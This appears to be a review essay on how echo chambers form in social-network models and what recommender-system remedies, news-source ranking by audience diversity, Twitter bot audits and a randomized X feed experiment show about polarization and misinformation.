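Users in the Sasahara model unfollow people for disagreeing with them, so it's not very surprising that they end up among people who agree. In *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, Törnberg (2025) asked whether segregation could arise from much weaker motives. Users in his model belong to groups, as on Reddit, and leave a group only when almost everyone they meet there disagrees with them. They don't influence or follow one another.

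The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed in 1971 that neighbourhoods can segregate almost completely even if every household is content when only 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The published version of the online model, in *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026), places 2,000 users at random in 20 communities and gives each a fixed opinion, 0 or 1. On its turn, a user meets ten random members of its community. If the share who agree is at or below a threshold, the user moves to another community picked at random, without knowing who is there.

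Segregation became nearly complete once the threshold reached about 10%, a much weaker demand than in Schelling's model. At that threshold, a user leaves after finding no more than one ally among ten people. In an evenly mixed community, the chance of this is 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1%, per turn. Each user gets about 50 turns in a run, so even if the community stayed evenly mixed, about 42% of its members would leave at some point by chance alone.

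These chance departures can give one side a majority. Once a community has split 60 to 40, a member of the minority has a 4.6% chance of leaving on each turn, against 0.17% for a member of the majority. Minority members are therefore about 28 times as likely to leave, and each departure makes the next more likely.

Törnberg's title also changed, for a similar reason. The 2025 title says that no homophily preference (a preference for similar people) is needed, but according to the preprint's text, "a weak homophily preference" governs the decision to move. The 2026 title rules out only a preference for homogeneity, which is accurate because these users would stay in a community where 70% of people disagreed with them, provided they kept meeting two or three who agreed.

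Törnberg also found that a filter bubble can reduce segregation. When he had an algorithm fill part of each user's sample with people who agreed with them, fewer users left and the communities stayed mixed. This result is nearly automatic under his settings, because if the algorithm guarantees two allies in every ten encounters, nobody meets so few that they leave. Still, people who find some support in a mixed group may be more willing to stay in it. The size of this effect on a real platform would depend on why people leave.

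Törnberg looked for evidence of this in r/MensRights, a Reddit forum that began with fairly varied members and later became a well-known echo chamber. Using comments from its founding in 2008 until 2015, he measured how far each user's language in a given month was from the forum's average. Among the quarter of users furthest from the average, 20.0% stopped posting for at least six months, compared with 13.5% of the quarter closest to it. This fits the model, but unusual language may reflect a different topic or style rather than disagreement, and some who left may have been losing interest in Reddit altogether. Törnberg presents the analysis as a plausibility check.

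The preprint argues that this probably doesn't carry over to follower networks, the kind that Sasahara and colleagues modelled. When someone leaves a group, the remaining members have one fewer ally, whereas unfollowing an account on Twitter changes only the user's own feed. This is convincing if opinions are fixed, but in the Sasahara model a user's new feed gradually changes her opinion, and with it what she posts. Some of her followers may then disagree with her posts and unfollow her in turn. Cascades could therefore happen in follower networks too, but only if users' opinions change.

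### How the recommender changes the route

The three rewiring rules in the original model affect only whom people follow next. On most platforms today, recommended posts also appear in the feed, where they can change opinions directly. Zhao and colleagues' extended model includes this effect. Each of its 500 users follows 15 accounts and sees up to ten recommended posts, which also count towards the opinion update. A user who unfollows someone can switch only to an account whose recommended post was concordant.

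The researchers compared two ways of choosing the posts. A link-based recommender picks authors who share many connections with the user, much like "friends of friends" suggestions. A content-based recommender picks the posts whose opinions are closest to the user's own. The researchers ran each of 1,024 combinations of settings 36 times.

In some runs, opinions divided into camps before the network segregated. In others, people sorted themselves into like-minded neighbourhoods while opinions across the whole population were still spread out, and the camps formed later. Which happens first depends largely on the balance between influence and rewiring. In two examples with random recommendations and a rewiring probability of 0.025, opinions divided first when influence was 0.05. When influence was 0.005, people changed their minds so slowly that the network segregated first.

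When influence and rewiring were about equally strong, content-based recommendation pushed the network towards segregating first. The rule for switching accounts probably explains part of this. A content-based recommender can nearly always suggest someone who agrees with the user, so a user who wants to drop an account can do so at once. A link-based recommender may suggest only friends of friends who disagree, leaving the user with nobody to switch to. In some runs where influence was much stronger than rewiring, however, content-based recommendation had the opposite effect.

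The order of segregation and polarization matters because segregation can set in before opinion surveys would show a problem. When segregation comes first, users surround themselves early with people who agree with them and form tightly knit groups. Networks that segregated first ended with 123% more closed triads than networks that polarized first under content-based recommendation, but only 17% more under link-based recommendation.

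Reposting also had a large effect. Without it, networks that segregated first almost always reached consensus eventually, but with it many stayed divided. Reposts carry messages beyond an author's own followers, so they can expose readers to opinions far from their own. For example, a friend at 0.3 may repost something at 0.6, which is too far away for a reader at 0. The reader may then unfollow someone over a message passed on by a friend they agree with. In networks that segregated first, reposting raised the number of such rewiring events by 34%.

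Content-based recommendation also had a benefit in populations that eventually agreed, where it often prevented a period of sharp division beforehand. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms change their recommendation strategy as a discussion develops.

Nobody has yet tested these routes against real data, and the simulated recommender has access to the exact opinion in every post, which no real one does. The 2010 Twitter comparison can't show which route occurred, because it matched a single network and not a sequence of events. Its fitted influence of 0.015 would be consistent with the segregation-first route if people unfollowed accounts much more readily than they changed their minds. Checking that would require a record of opinions and follows over the same months, starting before the camps formed.

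## What do the findings imply for the design of recommender systems?

Menczer and his co-authors have proposed several changes to how platforms suggest accounts and rank news sources. They have tested some in simulations and on old browsing records, but none on a live platform. Experiments on live platforms, including one of their own, have instead measured what existing recommenders do, and some of the results fit the proposals poorly.

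### Remedies that follow from the echo chamber model

*Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* ends with four suggestions, each aimed at a different part of the modeled process.

| Remedy | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Recommend fewer friends of friends | Closed triads, which bring a user the same message by two routes |
| Favour varied opinions among the friends of friends | New links that all go to people who agree |
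| Offer snoozing or selective blocking in place of unfollowing | The permanent loss of links to people who disagree |
| Warn users who are about to drop their only link to a kind of source | The loss of the last route by which such information arrives |

The advice against recommending friends of friends is based on the repost rule, which produced twice as many closed triads as random rewiring. But following this advice alone would not achieve much. Opinion clusters were similar under all the rewiring rules, so Sasahara and colleagues concluded that echo chambers come from selective unfollowing. With fewer closed triads, people would hear less repetition within their cluster, but the clusters would still form.

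Snoozing and warnings are meant to reduce unfollowing. In the model, even a little unfollowing is enough to produce echo chambers, so making it rarer would delay the split but not prevent it. On a real network, where users and topics keep changing, a long delay might be good enough.

Keeping a link to someone whose opinions a user ignores can still be useful, because that person also passes on messages from others. Suppose the confidence bound is 0.4, the user's opinion is at 0 and her friend's is at 0.5. Nothing the friend writes about his own views affects her. But if he reposts a message at 0.3, it is close enough to both of their opinions to influence them, and she would have missed it if she had unfollowed him.

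Recommending varied opinions is harder than it sounds, because, as the paper warns, it does not help to promote content that people will disregard. In the model, a recommender would need to find accounts that disagree with the user but still fall within her confidence bound, which means knowing both her opinion and her tolerance. (Zhao and colleagues' idea of changing the strategy as a discussion develops would also require the platform to know what stage the discussion had reached.)

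Sasahara and colleagues call for ethical and transparent user studies before any platform adopts such measures, partly to check that the measures don't create new vulnerabilities.

### Do more varied connections help misinformation?

A recommender that widens people's circles may also introduce them to people who spread falsehoods. Tommasel and Menczer (2022) examined this in *Do Recommender Systems Make Social Media More Susceptible to Misinformation Spreaders?*, using Twitter posts from 2020 about 772 COVID-19 claims that fact-checkers had rated. They kept 20,154 users and called a user a spreader if more than half of the posts that user shared concerned false claims. Six recommenders each suggested ten accounts to every user, based on the first 70% of the users' interactions.

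| Basis for recommending | Spreaders among suggested accounts | Spreaders among all users after the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 38.2% | 4.2% |
| Similar posts | 37.1% | 20.0% |
| Friends of friends, most popular first | 19.6% | 36.7% |
| Shared connections | 16.4% | 36.8% |
| Popularity | 16.4% | 36.6% |
| Patterns in past interactions | 16.1% | 36.9% |

The two recommenders that offered the most diverse accounts also suggested the most spreaders, probably because they did not favor popular accounts, most of which were not spreaders. Recommenders that relied on popularity or existing connections left many spreaders out. About 41% of users were spreaders at that point, so even random suggestions should include roughly that share.

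The last column shows the opposite pattern. In the simulation, users accept every suggestion and drop their oldest link each time. A user then looks at a fixed number of neighbours and copies them if they are all spreaders or all non-spreaders. Random suggestions scattered the spreaders across the network, so they seldom surrounded anyone. Tommasel and Menczer conclude that spreaders have to be well connected to have much effect.

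This rule favours whichever group is larger. If a user looks at two random neighbours from such a population, both are spreaders 17% of the time and both are non-spreaders 35%. Thorough mixing therefore shrinks the minority, whatever its members believe. Tommasel and Menczer acknowledge that the recommenders do not take trustworthiness into account and would have promoted non-spreaders in the same way if the groups had been reversed.

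The simulation also underestimated the actual spread. Using the interactions that took place in the later period, it ended with 34.5% of users as spreaders, compared with 80% in the data once the researchers included everyone's later posts. The counts of suggested accounts are therefore much better evidence than the simulated spread. The same caution applies to the finding that recommending friends of friends raised a measure of separation between spreaders and non-spreaders from 0.19 to 0.36, which supports the advice against recommending them.

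### Ranking news sources by who reads them

Tommasel and Menczer suggest giving recommenders information about trustworthiness. In *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (2020), Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues, including Menczer, had already proposed such a signal for news sites. They would rank a site higher if its audience is politically diverse.

The version from February 2022 tests the idea on the browsing records of 6,890 Americans, collected between 2016 and 2019. Participants had placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). A site's diversity is the variance of its visitors' positions on this scale. A site with equal numbers of 1s and 7s scores 9, and one with visitors spread evenly over the scale scores 4. A site that only independents read scores 0, so a high score requires readers from both parties and not just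 moderate readers.

The researchers measured reliability with scores from 0 to 100 by NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. A site's number of visitors had almost no correlation with its reliability (0.03). Audience diversity had a correlation of 0.38 with reliability, after adjusting for the audience's average partisanship. The relationship between diversity and reliability was nearly five times as strong among sites with mostly Republican audiences as among those with mostly Democratic ones.

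They then added diversity to collaborative filtering, a standard method that predicts a person's interest in a site from the habits of similar people. Each site gets a bonus on top of its predicted rating:

bonus = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ − 4.25))

Here δ is the site's diversity and 4.25 is the average over all sites. An average site gets a bonus of 0.5, a site at 6.25 gets 0.88 and a site at 2.25 gets 0.12. These differences are large enough that the bonus can easily outweigh the predicted rating. Ratings are based on the share of a person's visits that go to a site, with more weight for sites that few others visit, so a site that receives 1% of someone's visits and 0.01% of everyone's would have a rating of only about 0.1.

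The new ranking put more trustworthy sites at the top than standard collaborative filtering did. It also beat a ranking by popularity and the ranking implied by people's actual visits. The gain was largest for people who had been visiting the least trustworthy sites.

The recommendations seem to lose little relevance. Bhadani and colleagues found that precision, the share of recommended sites that matched the person's most-visited ones, fell only slightly. The drop was statistically significant only for short lists, but these matter a great deal because people pay most attention to the top of a feed. The personalised methods were also a weak standard of comparison, because ranking sites by overall popularity predicted visits better than either did.

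The more serious limitation is that the test could only reorder sites each person had already visited. The records therefore don't show whether someone would want to read a site they have never opened, which a recommender has to predict. The researchers had no data on satisfaction and call it an open question whether people would engage more with trustworthy content. They also note that an attacker could use fake accounts to make a site's audience look diverse, though platforms already have ways of detecting such accounts.

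Even if this ranking worked perfectly, it would make people's sources more reliable but not necessarily more varied, because a platform could send everyone to the same few trustworthy sites.

### What happened to accounts that followed Twitter's suggestions

Two audits placed automated accounts on Twitter to see where they would end up. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2020) was the earlier one and came from Menczer's group, which ran 15 "drifters" from July to December 2019. These accounts posted, liked, followed and unfollowed at random times and could not interpret content. Three drifters started from each of *The Nation*, *The Washington Post*, *USA Today*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Breitbart News.

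Most drifters ended up among accounts that shared the politics of the first account they followed. Those that started from Breitbart were in denser networks than those in the centre, and almost 15% of the links in their feeds led to low-credibility sites, not counting Breitbart. Those that started on the left moved towards the centre. Chen and colleagues found no strong or consistent political bias in the feed and attributed the pattern mainly to interactions with other users, but they could not evaluate Twitter's friend recommendations.

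In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) ran 20 Twitter accounts before the 2022 American midterm elections. Each account began by following one Senate candidate, a Democrat or a Republican. Half then followed the accounts that Twitter's "Who to Follow" panel suggested. The others followed accounts retweeted by those they already followed, much like users under the repost rule in the echo chamber model. For comparison, the researchers sampled 928 real followers of the same candidates.

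| | Followed Twitter's suggestions | Followed retweeted accounts | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning friends, Republican start | 19.6% | 78.9% | 42.5% |
| Left-leaning friends, Democratic start | 40.5% | 51.2% | 46.7% |
| Network density, Republican start | 0.19 | 0.13 | not measured |
| Network density, Democratic start | 0.18 | 0.07 | not measured |

Density measures what share of the possible links between an account's friends exist. Twitter's suggestions led to the densest networks, as one would expect from recommending friends of friends, but these networks were also the least one-sided.

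This weakens the case against closed triads. In the model, tightly knit groups echo a single view because their members already agree, whereas on Twitter a tightly knit group could contain people who did not. Density isn't a direct count of closed triads, but the evidence suggests that a platform shouldn't infer a network's politics from its shape. Recommending fewer friends of friends might backfire if people found new accounts through retweets instead. The advice to favour varied opinions among friends of friends is much less affected, and Twitter's recommender may already have been doing something similar, intentionally or not.

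There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the 19.6% figure. The remaining friends included accounts that posted nothing political, which the researchers classed as neutral. Suggesting celebrities and football clubs would also have lowered the figure. But two accounts that started from Republicans did end up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts.

The sample is also very small, with five accounts for each combination of party and method, and Twitter suspended one of them. Since each account started from a single friend, a few early choices could have changed its whole network. None of the accounts posted or liked anything, as real users might. But in all five Republican pairs, the account that followed retweets had more potential exposure to election rumours than the one that followed Twitter's suggestions, which would happen by chance only one time in 32 if the method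 made no difference.

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the accounts to compare Twitter's algorithmic feed with its chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts in time order. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the algorithm moved the average position of posts' authors about 0.12 to the right, while having a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one made a difference of 1.54. If that holds for real users, which accounts a platform suggests may matter more than how it orders posts. The ranking is still a concern, because for accounts with right-leaning networks, election rumours appeared in 28.3% of sessions on the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.2% on the chronological one.

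### Switching X's algorithm on and off

These audits can't show whether a recommender changes anyone's mind. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this on existing users of X (formerly Twitter) in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

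About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among them, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several current issues than those who stayed:

- 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6%.
- 40.9% held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, against 33.4%.
- They gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.

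Across all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but came from only seven weeks of use. Neither party identification nor affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, changed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it.

Gauthier and colleagues think changes in whom people followed help explain this difference. The algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists, and 11.7% of those who switched to it followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers found that a chronological feed for these users would hold 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as before.

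This mechanism is plausible, and the chronological feeds are good evidence for part of it, since they show that new follows alone can change what someone sees. But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers never directly observed its effect continuing afterwards. They also didn't assign follows at random. People who had chosen the chronological feed may have been easier to influence, as the researchers acknowledge. The University of St.Gallen's statement that the continued following "explains the asymmetry" is too strong. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), noted that it is also unknown whether the effect persists in the long term.

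The experiment gives little support to the idea that more opposing content will moderate people's views. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% on the chronological feed to 9.3% on the algorithmic one, but their opinions hardly changed. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change in opinion, though the conservative share of the political posts they saw rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. The sample was too small for a reliable comparison between parties, but the pattern fits Sasahara and colleagues' warning about content that people disregard.

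The most useful finding for design is that a feed also works as a friend recommender. A platform could stop suggesting friends of friends and still reshape people's networks through the posts it shows them. Going back to a chronological feed would leave in place any follows the algorithm had encouraged.

Gauthier and colleagues also cite an independent experiment that comes closer to testing a remedy. Researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity up or down in people's X feeds, and this influenced affective polarization. But the experiment targeted hostility rather than the range of opinions or sources.

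The remedies suggested by Menczer and his co-authors need similar trials. Platforms were already introducing snooze buttons when Sasahara and colleagues wrote, but the availability of these buttons does not show whether they keep people in contact with those who disagree with them. A platform could test this by giving a random half of its users the button, or a warning before they unfollow someone, and recording months later whom users still follow and what they read.
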